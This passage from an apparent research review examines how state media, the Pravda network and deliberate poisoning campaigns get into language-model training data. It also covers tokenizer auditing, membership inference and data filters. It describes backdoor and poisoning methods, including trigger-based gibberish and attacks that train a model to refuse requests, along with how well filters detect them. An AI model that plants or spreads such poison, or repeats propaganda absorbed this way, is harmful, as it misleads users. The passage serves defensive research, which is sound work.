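After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80 per cent of the questions in Chinese. All three kinds of text raised the rate, so some of the effect comes from training on any Chinese text. Scripted news raised it most, and the comparison with matched news on the same events helps to isolate the effect of the scripting. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary text answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is not.

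The effect also spread to other languages. It was largest in Traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which matches the order of their token overlap with Simplified Chinese. English also showed some effect. This result comes closer than the fine-tuning studies of cross-lingual backdoors to showing how slanted pretraining text in one language affects others. It doesn't prove that the effect spreads through shared tokens, because these languages are also linked by history and vocabulary.

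The size of the effect can't be generalized to commercial models. The scripted articles came in one block at the end of Llama 2's training, whereas in a commercial model's training data they would be scattered among billions of other documents.

### Different answers in different languages

If state media shape a model mainly through one language, its answers should differ between languages. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language had produced which answer, judged the answer to the Chinese-language prompt more favourable to China's government in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language prompt about half the time.

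The researchers then used a language model as the judge, which let them test more systems. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6 per cent of cases for GPT-3.5, close to the human judges' result, and in 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. Questions taken from real chatbot conversations gave similar results.

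A further test covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, questions in the local language tended to produce answers more favourable to the government than the same questions in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern in a newer test of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

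These comparisons show the direction of a difference but not its size, since a slightly warmer answer counts as much as outright propaganda. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) counted answers that contained Chinese state propaganda, and found few. In Traditional Chinese, there were 29 among 1,200 answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 19 among 1,200 from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In English, there was one from DeepSeek-R1 and two from o3-mini-high. The American model's higher count in Chinese is what one would expect if both models had learned from similar Chinese text.

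Training data cannot explain every difference between languages, and a developer's choices can also make a model's answers differ by language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model was more biased about Taiwan in English than in Chinese, by 40 percentage points. If the bias came only from Chinese web text, it should be at least as strong in Chinese. The paper suggests that the developer deliberately trained the model for foreign audiences, but calls this speculative.

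These studies traced state text into a training collection only for Chinese. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, would let researchers run the same search in many more languages.

### The Pravda network and the dispute over data voids

The Pravda network offers better evidence of intent. Its roughly 150 websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, with translations into dozens of languages, and produce no articles of their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites are so awkward to use that the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, concluded that people were not the main audience. The group coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing false stories in bulk to influence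 language models.

A network that publishes in dozens of languages can make the same claim in each one, so it does not need cross-lingual transfer, which was very weak for facts learned in pretraining.

Other evidence of intent comes from Russian propagandists. John Mark Dougan, an American who works in Moscow, told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The plans include reference websites built for AI developers to collect, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. These are only plans, and the agency has reason to exaggerate what it can do because it depends on government money.

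The first prominent audit came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories and reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots debunked the claims in 48 per cent of answers and were inconclusive in 18 per cent.

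In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for choosing obscure ones. Their alternative explanation is data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic finds only the unreliable pages.

Researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions from two cities, eight times each, for 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site. All 34 answered narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones the researchers had written to match particular Pravda stories. Three questions about widely debunked claims led to no Pravda links. Nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, so the choice of search system probably matters too.

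This is good evidence that users who ask ordinary questions in English rarely encounter the network. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because the 416 answers come from only 13 questions. A data void is also where a flood of articles would be most effective, so the two explanations are compatible, as Lawfare also suggests. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would choose its topics more carefully than Pravda does. But a network that copies everything will fill some voids by chance, with little effort.

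Later tests produced very different rates, largely because they asked different questions. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test chatbots on false stories from Russia, China and Iran for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics with little mainstream coverage for its brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The think tank Demos tested claims from a single sanctioned Russian outlet, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) asked about the 2026 Latvian election and recorded which sources the answers cited.

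| Test | Size | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 chatbots, 15 false stories | Answer repeats the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 answers | Answer supports the false claim | 5% |
| NPR | 6 chatbots, 30 questions | Answer debunks the claim throughout | About 75% |
| GDI | 128 answers from each of 2 models | Answer repeats a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% |
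| Demos, via InternetUA | 3,000 answers from 5 models | Answer supports the outlet's claim | About 17% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 answers | Answer cites a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Russian 34.6%, English 9.8%, Latvian 4.0% |

The high rates in GDI's test fit the data-void explanation. The Latvian results fit it less well, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Most of these sources were openly Russian state media and institutions, and Pravda accounted for only 1 per cent of the hostile citations. Data voids may explain why chatbots cite obscure sites such as Pravda's, whereas answers in Russian cite state media because it is prominent in Russian search results. The Latvian study also rated the answers as generally factual, and citing a hostile source is much less harmful than giving a false answer.

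The differences between languages are the most important result for multilingual models. NPR and Alyukov et al. asked their questions only in English, so their reassuring figures don't apply to people who ask in Russian.

### Live search and training

These audits mostly measured live search, in which a chatbot copies text from the web pages it finds into the model's input. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the effect ends when the search system blocks the page. Training on the text does change the weights, and blocking the website afterwards doesn't undo that.

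Timing often shows whether a false answer came from training data or live search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists, which chatbots repeated less than 24 hours later. That is far too fast for pretraining, so despite the essay's title, the answers probably came from live search. The false stories in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the researchers collected the answers in mid-July, so most of the stories were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. The Latvian study also attributes its results mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, partly because exposure didn't rise before the election.

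In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for evidence that language models had been trained on Pravda content. The lab counted pages from Pravda's English-language site in Common Crawl and found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a full list of its pages for crawlers, which helps explain the growth, though ordinary news sites do this too.

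A single monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 propaganda pages were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002 per cent of it. DFRLab still expects them to skew future models and cites the finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model. But those documents trained the model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, not to adopt an opinion. Graf and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They planted slanted texts about companies, and ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the effect. Any effect of the propaganda seems most likely on subjects that few other pages discuss, and in languages with little other text.

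DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. It gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model without chatbot training, and let the model continue the text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so DFRLab used older material.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
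| Article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites | Empty pages without the article text | No |
| Press release from Chinese state television on a Glassbridge site | Yes, with its text | Almost word for word |

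The Glassbridge news pages were empty because Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the script that loads their text. Reliable Russian News had thousands of archived pages that left no detectable trace, perhaps because Meta's filters removed them. Developers also differ in what they exclude. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda sites and filtered Russian-language text on certain topics, which they believed nobody had done before.

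Propaganda can also enter training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia editors had cited Pravda sites as sources. A developer who blocks the network could still train on its claims through Wikipedia. Fact-checks can enter the training data too. Researchers quoted by NPR found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers about the claims they address.

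### What outsiders can infer about a closed model

Outsiders can only infer what a closed model's training data contains. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from CulturaX. A correct completion is good evidence that the model trained on the phrase, but it doesn't identify the source document, because the phrase may have appeared on thousands of pages. A failed completion is only weak evidence that the phrase was absent, because models don't memorize most of their training data.

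Even a full list of the documents wouldn't show that they caused a particular answer. To show that, researchers would need to train a second model in the same way on the same data without those documents, then compare the two models' answers. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, which Waight and colleagues name as a main limitation of their work. Their Llama 2 experiment is only a partial substitute. They rely on several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion, though each could have another explanation. Together, this evidence makes it probable that state media influence commercial models, but doesn't establish by how much.

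The evidence that the Pravda network has affected models through training is weaker. Its pages are in Common Crawl, but no test described here has shown that a model learned a false claim from them. To test this fairly, researchers would need to take a model whose training data ends well after 2024, turn off its web search, and ask it about claims that appeared mainly on Pravda sites.

### Campaigns to publish corrupt text

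In 2026, a group that describes itself as industry insiders launched Poison Fountain. According to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the campaign asks website owners to add links that direct AI crawlers to poisoned training data. The Register's source, who works for a major US technology company, asked to remain anonymous. Red Hot Cyber reports that the campaign also encourages visitors to store and spread the data themselves. The organisers consider regulation ineffective and want to damage the technology instead.

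The Poison Fountain campaign's intent is clear, but its expectations rest on a generous reading of the research. The Register reports that it drew on a paper from October 2025, apparently the study by Souly and colleagues, which the campaign takes to show that a few documents can degrade a model. However, that study planted a backdoor using documents that all shared one trigger. It provides no evidence that 250 documents without a shared trigger can make a model worse in general.

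The campaign's text also has to get past the developers' filters, and developers can learn what to look for from a public appeal. There seems to be no available measurement of how much of the text has reached a training set. Graf and colleagues argue that researchers need this kind of estimate before they can judge an attack on pretraining data.

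## Detection tests: why a tokenizer is harder to audit than text

Many developers keep their training text secret but publish the tokenizer, even for closed models, because customers who pay by the token want to know how many they will use. Whether tokenizer manipulation is harder to audit than poisoned text, as is often claimed, depends on the kind of manipulation and on whether the auditor has anything to compare the tokenizer with.

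### Why a vocabulary is hard to read

A vocabulary entry is harder to audit than a suspicious web page because it is only a string and a number, while the page has an address, often a date, and enough text to show what its author wanted readers to believe. Someone who finds "davidjl" in the vocabulary can't tell from the entry that it is part of a username, which pages it came from, or whether anyone meant it to become a token. Reviewers would also need to read many languages. The audit of GPT-4o's Chinese tokens took twelve native speakers, and Hayase and colleagues estimate that 68 languages each supplied at least 0.1 per cent of the text used to train that tokenizer.

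Auditors can seldom get the text that would explain why an entry is in the vocabulary. Alqahtani and colleagues say that developers document their preprocessing poorly and rarely validate the resulting vocabulary. They consider this worse for tokenizers than for other parts of a model, because a faulty entry becomes fixed and carries over into training and deployment. They present this as a position and report no new experiments.

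Automatic scanners may not help either, because a scanner that looks for malicious code or unusual weights does not check whether one ordinary word has been assigned another's token ID.

An auditor also cannot find odd entries by comparing one developer's vocabulary with another's, because the vocabularies differ too much. Tong and colleagues compared the first 120,000 tokens of several commercial tokenizers. The most similar pair, DeepSeek-R1's and Llama 3's, had a Jaccard index of 0.385, meaning that 38.5 per cent of the tokens found in either list were in both. Each list therefore had about 53,000 tokens that the other lacked, and presumably nearly all of them were harmless.

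### Why it is easier to check than a corpus

A vocabulary is tiny compared with a training corpus. A reader who spent five seconds on each of 200,000 tokens would finish in about seven working weeks, while reading a trillion tokens of training text at five tokens a second would take more than 6,000 years. Software can search a corpus much faster, but only for something the auditor already suspects, and one attacker's 250 documents may have nothing in common with another's.

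The tokenizer is also deterministic, so a test that exposes a fault once will expose it every time. A poisoned model, by contrast, may give bad answers only when its input contains a secret trigger, and even then only some of the time.

Alqahtani and colleagues point out that many checks, such as measuring how many tokens each language needs for the same amount of text, work on existing models without retraining. Detectors of under-trained tokens and the classifier for polluted Chinese tokens can also narrow a vocabulary to a short list, but someone still has to work out how each token got into the vocabulary.

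### How the answer depends on the attack

An altered tokenizer file is much easier to audit than poisoned text if the auditor has a trusted copy. A program can compare the two files entry by entry and list every difference, so the auditor doesn't need to understand the languages involved. Comparing hashes is enough if both files are in the same format, but converting a model to another format changes the hash even when the vocabulary is intact.

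An auditor without a trusted copy of the tokenizer can still partly check it against the rules of BPE. Each merged token must be the two parts of its merge joined together, so if someone replaces the token's text, it no longer matches the merge. An attacker could edit the merge list to match, and no published test seems to have measured how well this check works.

Ordinary performance tests are a poor way to audit a tokenizer. *Train It and Forget It* deleted random merges from the tokenizer of Qwen2, an open model. The model's scores on multiple-choice questions and translation hardly changed until about 70,000 of the roughly 151,000 merges were gone.

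A vocabulary built from bad text has no clean copy to compare it with, because the developer's own file contains the unwanted tokens. Outsiders can still find those tokens more easily than the text they came from, since the vocabulary is public and the text is not. The developer can search the training sample for a suspicious token to find the pages that supplied it. But finding no suspicious tokens is only weak evidence that the rest of the data is clean, since a backdoor doesn't need its own token and most poison would not noticeably change the vocabulary.

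A transplanted token is the hardest of these to find by inspecting files, because the harmful vector exists only after the transplant. Liu and colleagues tried spectral filters, which look for unusual patterns in the embeddings, but the filters missed it.

However, whoever runs the tool knows which rows it added and can compare the base model's answers before and after the transplant. Liu and colleagues describe procedures for quarantining or testing new rows before accepting them, but mergekit, a widely used tool, accepts them automatically by default. Comparing answers would easily reveal a token that appears in most of them, but a hidden watermark, another use they mention, might appear too rarely to be noticed. For this attack, testing the finished model is much more informative than reading either vocabulary.

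### Estimating the language mixture from the merge order

An auditor who can't see a tokenizer's training text can still estimate the text's composition with data mixture inference, which Hayase and colleagues used on commercial tokenizers. They count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in sample text from each language. Suppose there are only two languages, and three pairs have these invented counts per 1,000 words.

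| Pair | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 2 |
| q + u | 3 | 15 |
| w + h | 9 | 1 |

Let α be the share of English in the tokenizer's training text. If the merge list has "th" before "qu", then "th" must have been at least as frequent in the mixture:

30α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 3α + 15(1 − α)

This gives α ≥ 0.325. If "qu" comes before "wh", then

3α + 15(1 − α) ≥ 9α + 1(1 − α)

and α can't be more than 0.7. Two comparisons have already limited English to between 32.5 and 70 per cent of the text, and a real merge list allows a huge number of them.

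In general, let α<sub>i</sub> be the share of language *i*, m<sub>t</sub> the pair merged at step *t*, and c<sub>i,t</sub>(*p*) the count of pair *p* in the sample for language *i* after all the earlier merges. Every other pair *p* must then satisfy

Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i,t</sub>(m<sub>t</sub>) ≥ Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i,t</sub>(*p*)

Because the auditor's samples differ from the developer's text, some of these inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore add two non-negative allowances to the left side, v<sub>t</sub> for the merge and v<sub>p</sub> for the competing pair. They then choose the shares that minimise the sum of all the allowances. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every unknown appears only multiplied by a fixed number. The full program can have tens of billions of constraints, so the software starts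 with a few and repeatedly adds those that its current solution violates. Analysing a commercial tokenizer can take up to a day.

The allowances might help find planted tokens. A large v<sub>t</sub> suggests that a pair was more common in the tokenizer's training text than the estimated mixture can explain, as a planted string would be. No published audit seems to have used them this way. One obstacle is that the method uses only the first part of a long merge list, and planted tokens would probably be near the end.

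### How accurate the estimates are

Hayase and colleagues tested their method on 100 tokenizers per setting, which they had trained on known mixtures. The table shows the typical error per category in percentage points, converted from their average scores. The simpler methods relied on either how compactly the tokenizer encodes each category or which category each token belongs to.

| Training text | Random guess | Better of two simpler methods | Data mixture inference |
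|---|---|---|---|
| 10 natural languages | 12 | 5 | 0.015 |
| 112 natural languages | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.014 |
| 10 programming languages | 12 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 5 kinds of English text | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 10 natural languages, with samples from a different source | 12 | not given | 1.7 |

For the last row, they trained the tokenizers on web text but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles, which raised the typical error more than a hundredfold. Real auditors don't have the developer's text, so their errors are probably closer to the last row than to the first. An error of 1.7 percentage points would hardly affect the estimate that 39 per cent of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not English, but it would be larger than the estimated share of Hindi, 1.4 per cent. Errors per language should be smaller, though, when the text is divided among more than a hundred categories. Leaving up to 50 of the 112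 languages out of the calculation also made the estimates worse, but they remained much better than guesses.

The results for Meta's first Llama tokenizer show that the method's estimates of language deserve more trust than its estimates of source. Meta said that the Wikipedia text in the model's training data covered twenty languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script. The method attributed 95.7 per cent of the tokenizer's training text to those languages and code, and found no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi. But it estimated that books made up 23.1 per cent of the text, compared with the 4.5 per cent Meta reported for the model's training data, and that ordinary web pages made up 11.3 per cent, compared with 82 per cent.

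Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture, with more books. The method may also overestimate books. It estimated that they made up between 7 and 26 per cent of the training data for every tokenizer studied, including 15.4 per cent for GPT-2, whose training data wasn't meant to include any. When the samples matched the training text, the method was least accurate at distinguishing kinds of English.

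Mixture estimates can show that a language is missing or overrepresented, but they aren't designed to find spam. Chinese isn't among the eight most common non-English languages in the GPT-4o estimate, and the estimate doesn't reveal the gambling slogans that native speakers found by reading the tokens. An auditor could add a sample of such spam as a separate category, but would first have to suspect that it was there.

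### Testing whether a website was in the training sample

An auditor who already suspects a particular website can use membership inference to test whether the tokenizer's training sample included it. Common words are useless for this, since "the" becomes a token whether or not the site was included. A rare string that the site uses often is more informative.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* makes this precise with the threshold rule described in the theory section. Let *f* be the number of times the site uses a string, *B* the number of times it occurs elsewhere in the sample, and θ the number needed for a token. The string is in the vocabulary with probability

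P(*B* ≥ θ − *f*) if the site was included, and P(*B* ≥ θ) if it was not.

Suppose a rare string has a 0.8 probability of being in the vocabulary if the site was included and 0.05 if it wasn't. Finding the string is then 16 times as likely if the site was included. For a common word, both probabilities are close to 1, so finding it is almost no evidence either way. The best possible test adds the logarithms of these ratios over all the site's strings. This treats the strings as independent, which is only approximately true.

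In practice, nobody knows *B*, so researchers train "shadow" tokenizers on similar text, some with the site and some without. Tong and colleagues discard tokens that appear in both groups and measure how much the remaining tokens overlap with the vocabulary under test. Training their 96 shadow tokenizers took little more than two hours. The newer method calculates the share of the site's text made up of tokens that few shadow tokenizers contain, then checks whether this share is higher than expected for a site that wasn't included. It needs only 8 to 20 shadow tokenizers.

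Both papers used the English websites and the scale from 0.5 to 1 described in the theory section. The last two columns give the share of included sites that each method finds when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

| Vocabulary size | Score, Tong and colleagues | Score, newer method | Sites found, Tong and colleagues | Sites found, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
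| 140,000 | 0.736 | 0.816 | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| 200,000 | 0.771 | 0.875 | 34.6% | 36.8% |

The newer method separates the two groups better overall, but it finds fewer sites at a low false-alarm rate unless the vocabulary is large. An auditor would care most about false alarms. If an auditor suspected 1,000 sites and only 10 were in the sample, the test would, at the best rates in the table, find about 4 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 10 others.

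Larger sites are easier to recognise. With 200,000 tokens, Tong and colleagues' method scored 0.747 for sites with fewer than 400 pages and 0.882 for those with 800 to 1,200. An auditor who suspects a network of spam sites should therefore probably test all the sites' pages together.

These tests assume that the auditor knows how the developer trained the tokenizer and can collect similar text. Neither is certain for a commercial tokenizer, and results on English websites may not hold for a multilingual sample. A positive result applies only to the tokenizer's training data, since the model may have trained on a different mixture, as the Llama estimates suggest.

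### Privacy measures that hide evidence

Membership inference can be an attack or an audit, depending on who uses it. Tong and colleagues see it as a threat to privacy and give the example of "davidjl", a token that shows a Reddit user's activity was in the training data. A researcher looking for the source of a polluted token would run the same test. Hayase and colleagues likewise mention that mixture estimates could help attackers choose which kinds of data to target and help auditors find underrepresented languages.

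Developers can make a tokenizer less revealing by pruning its rare tokens. Tong and colleagues removed every token that occurred fewer than 64 times in the training sample. With a vocabulary of 200,000, this lowered their method's score from 0.771 to 0.717. The pruned tokenizer needed only about 0.5 per cent more tokens for English encyclopaedia text and 1.1 per cent more for code.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* examined whether such measures still work against a tester who knows about them and adapts. None reduced the score to 0.5 at commercial vocabulary sizes.

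| Measure | Score after adapting |
|---|---|
| Pruning tokens with fewer than 64 occurrences | 0.761 |
| Pruning tokens with fewer than 256 occurrences | About 0.59 |
| Removing the tokens most typical of included sites | 0.694 |
| Merging pairs in a partly random order | 0.710–0.712 |
| Limiting how much each site contributes | 0.725 |

Removing a site's typical tokens leaves another clue, because the site's text then splits into unusually many fragments. The strictest pruning worked best but removed about 115,000 tokens, more than half of the largest vocabulary. Limiting each site's contribution scored 0.523 with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, which looked almost perfect, so a test on a small tokenizer would have been misleading.

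With a vocabulary of 80,000, the newer method scored higher after pruning (0.82) than before it (0.75). This is puzzling, because deleting information should not make a site easier to recognise. The researchers retuned the method for the pruned tokenizers, so the two figures may not be comparable.

Pruning conflicts with auditing most for rare tokens that come from a single source, because these tokens are the strongest evidence of where the text came from. Pruning removes a planted token from the vocabulary, but the attacker's text stays in the model's training data, and the auditor loses the clue that might have led to it.

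### Encoding text without the merge list

A developer could also withhold the merge list, which data mixture inference depends on. *Train It and Forget It* tested whether a trained model still works when text is split without that list, using two methods. The first works from left to right and always takes the longest string in the vocabulary. The second picks the split with the fewest tokens. If the vocabulary contains "har", "harb", "o", "ur" and "bour", the first method splits "harbour" into "harb", "o" and "ur", and the second splits it into "har" and "bour".

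The researchers encoded prompts for Qwen2-7B-Instruct in both ways, without retraining the model. For comparison, they shuffled the merge list. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The last column compares the model's continuations of scientific texts with human writing on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Encoding | General-knowledge questions | Czech to English (BLEU) | Similarity to human text |
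|---|---|---|---|
| Standard merges | 65.6% | 18.4 | 0.904 |
| Longest match from the left | 70.5% | 12.8 | 0.985 |
| Fewest tokens | 67.8% | 13.0 | 0.927 |
| Shuffled merges | 61.7% | 3.5 | 0.245 |

The paper's description of the translation losses as small is fair for German but not for Czech, where the BLEU score fell by almost a third. COMET, the paper's main translation measure, shows a milder Czech loss, but it is less informative here because it scored the shuffled merges practically the same as the two better methods. The gains on general-knowledge questions are odd, since the model had never trained on text split in these ways, and they may not hold for other models because only one was tested. The researchers warn that their findings might not apply to low-resource languages, so speakers of those languages could bear most of the loss in performance that comes with the added privacy.

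A developer also might not gain much privacy by withholding the merge list. The paper assumes that the vocabulary alone doesn't reveal the order of the merges, but many tokenizers number their tokens in that order. To hide it, the developer would also have to shuffle the token IDs before training the model. Even then, membership inference would work, because the best methods need only the list of tokens and how often a site uses each one. The researchers acknowledge that withholding the merge list makes a model less transparent, and they don't recommend it where transparency matters more than secrecy.

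## Defences and the evidence for them

Defences can act on web text, vocabulary training, released files, the finished model, or the text users give it. Developers designed most of these defences to improve quality or save tokens, and few researchers have tested them against deliberate poisoning.

### Checking where text comes from

If a dataset lists only web addresses, a page can change after it is listed, for example because an attacker buys the domain. The publisher could store a hash of each page with its address so that the download software rejects any page that has changed. This check would also reject pages whose owners had only corrected a typo. Distributing the text itself, as Common Crawl does, protects against later changes, but the stored copy keeps any poison that was on the page when the crawler visited. Comparing two snapshots of Wikipedia could expose a malicious edit that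 volunteers have since reverted.

Graf and colleagues propose a similar comparison for ordinary web pages that would treat new comments as a risk. They also suggest removing comments before text extraction, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. They tested none of these ideas. Removing comments would stop the attack they studied but also discard genuine discussion. Site owners could help too. WordPress runs 85 per cent of the pages with comments, and about 23 per cent of such pages accept comments from people without an account.

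### What ordinary filters remove

In the comment study, rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8 per cent of the extracted pages. An English-language check passed 40.4 per cent of those pages, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what remained. Deduplication made no difference because it compared whole documents and the comments were on different pages.

Whether a page passed these filters depended mostly on the rest of its content, not on the planted comment. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments didn't clearly survive more often. A comment of about 37 words probably has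 little effect on the score of a long page.

Filters have more effect when the poison fills a whole document. As described earlier, a quality classifier rejected all the crafted text in *Winter Soldier*. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest a perplexity filter would also work, and report an average perplexity of 8.6 for their poison. But if 8.6 is the perplexity itself and not its logarithm, it is far below the value of 100 that marked gibberish in the pretraining experiments, and a filter for incoherent text would miss the poison.

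Rewriting pages with a language model removes some poison without having to detect it. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages one paragraph at a time.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
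| Claims that one company is better | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived rewriting in 70 per cent of cases, so rewriting mainly breaks their link to an odd trigger. It would probably work less well against a trigger that looks like normal text, such as a company's name in a file path. It also requires running a model over the entire corpus.

### Filters that look for poison

Detectors built to find unusual text have done badly on fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean mathematics examples, then tested three anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge. The researchers set the cut-off to flag 2 per cent of the examples. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, whereas flagging 2 per cent at random would find about two. The poisoned examples were well written and on topic, so they had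 few unusual features to detect.

Another approach removes examples with a high loss, meaning those that the model still predicts badly after some training. It assumes that a model learns the real task faster than the planted behaviour. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this defence on an attack that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Discarding half of the 10,000 training examples removed only 48 per cent of the poisoned ones, about what random removal would achieve. According to the paper, refusing is easier to learn than writing a full answer, so the poisoned examples don't have an unusually high loss.

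*TraceGuard* (2026) reports more encouraging results, but for collections of captioned images. The method looks for patterns that many suspicious examples share, and it doesn't need to know how much poison there is. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations and kept more clean data than some competing methods. The paper lists attackers who adapt to the filter and false alarms on clean collections as important limits. These results don't carry over directly to language model pretraining, where poisoned documents may have little in common except the claim they make.

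### How well filters work in small languages

Filtering by language is unreliable on ordinary web text. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had volunteers label 373,230 lines in 109 languages and language varieties, then tested eight language identification tools. They measured F1, which combines how much of a language's text a tool finds with how often its labels are correct, and has a maximum of 100. GlotLID, the tool with the widest coverage, scored 96.5 on professionally translated text but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it supports. The two tests cover different languages, which may explain part of the gap.

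The true error rate could be higher, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing tools to find the pages for volunteers to label. The test is missing any text that those tools don't recognise. A large language model isn't an obvious replacement for these tools. On other test data for African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6.

Rules developed for English also need adjustment for other languages. *Mangosteen* (2025), a report on a Thai corpus, found that three standard language identifiers failed on Thai. The developers raised the minimum document length from 50 to 200 words because most shorter pages in their sample were low-quality or came from pornography and gambling sites. This should reduce the kind of spam that appeared in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary, though it also removes any good short pages.

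Quality classifiers can now cover many more languages. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, translated about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English classifiers. The translation took about 750 H100 GPU-hours. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text, and kept the highest-scoring 10 per cent of documents in each language.

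The filter improved average benchmark accuracy from 38.5 to 41.4 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters. A variant of the filter raised average accuracy from 52.9 to 53.4 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens. In languages outside the 100, the scores still tended to agree with those of language model judges, but their values shifted. A single cut-off would therefore be unfair to some languages. Ranking documents within each language avoids this problem.

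Sabolčec and colleagues didn't test their classifier on poisoned data, and it could help an attacker. It gives high scores to text that reads like educational material, and a false claim can be written that way. Suppose the corpus for a small language has 1,000 documents, ten of them planted and well written. If all ten pass a filter that keeps the 100 highest-scoring documents, their share rises from 1 to 10 per cent.

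### Counting sources when learning a vocabulary

A developer can clean the tokenizer's sample before training on it, as KORMo's developers did by leaving out crawled text. A developer could also train a trial tokenizer, look for spam among its tokens, remove the pages responsible and train again. Zhang and colleagues' detector could help with Chinese tokens, but this use of it is untested. Giving small languages more weight also multiplies any poison in their data.

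Cleaning doesn't change the fact that BPE counts every repeat from a single source. *From Where Words Come* changes this for program code by counting repositories as well as occurrences. Its best version chooses the pair with the highest value of

*F* × log *R* × *L*

where *F* is the pair's frequency, *R* the number of repositories that contain it and *L* the number of programming languages. A pair found in a single repository scores 0, because log 1 is 0, however often that repository repeats it. If all 11 copies of "zqx" in the earlier example came from one source, they would no longer earn it a token.

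The researchers trained tokenizers with 32,768 tokens each, and a 100-million-parameter model for each tokenizer. They then tested the 646 most suspicious tokens of each model.

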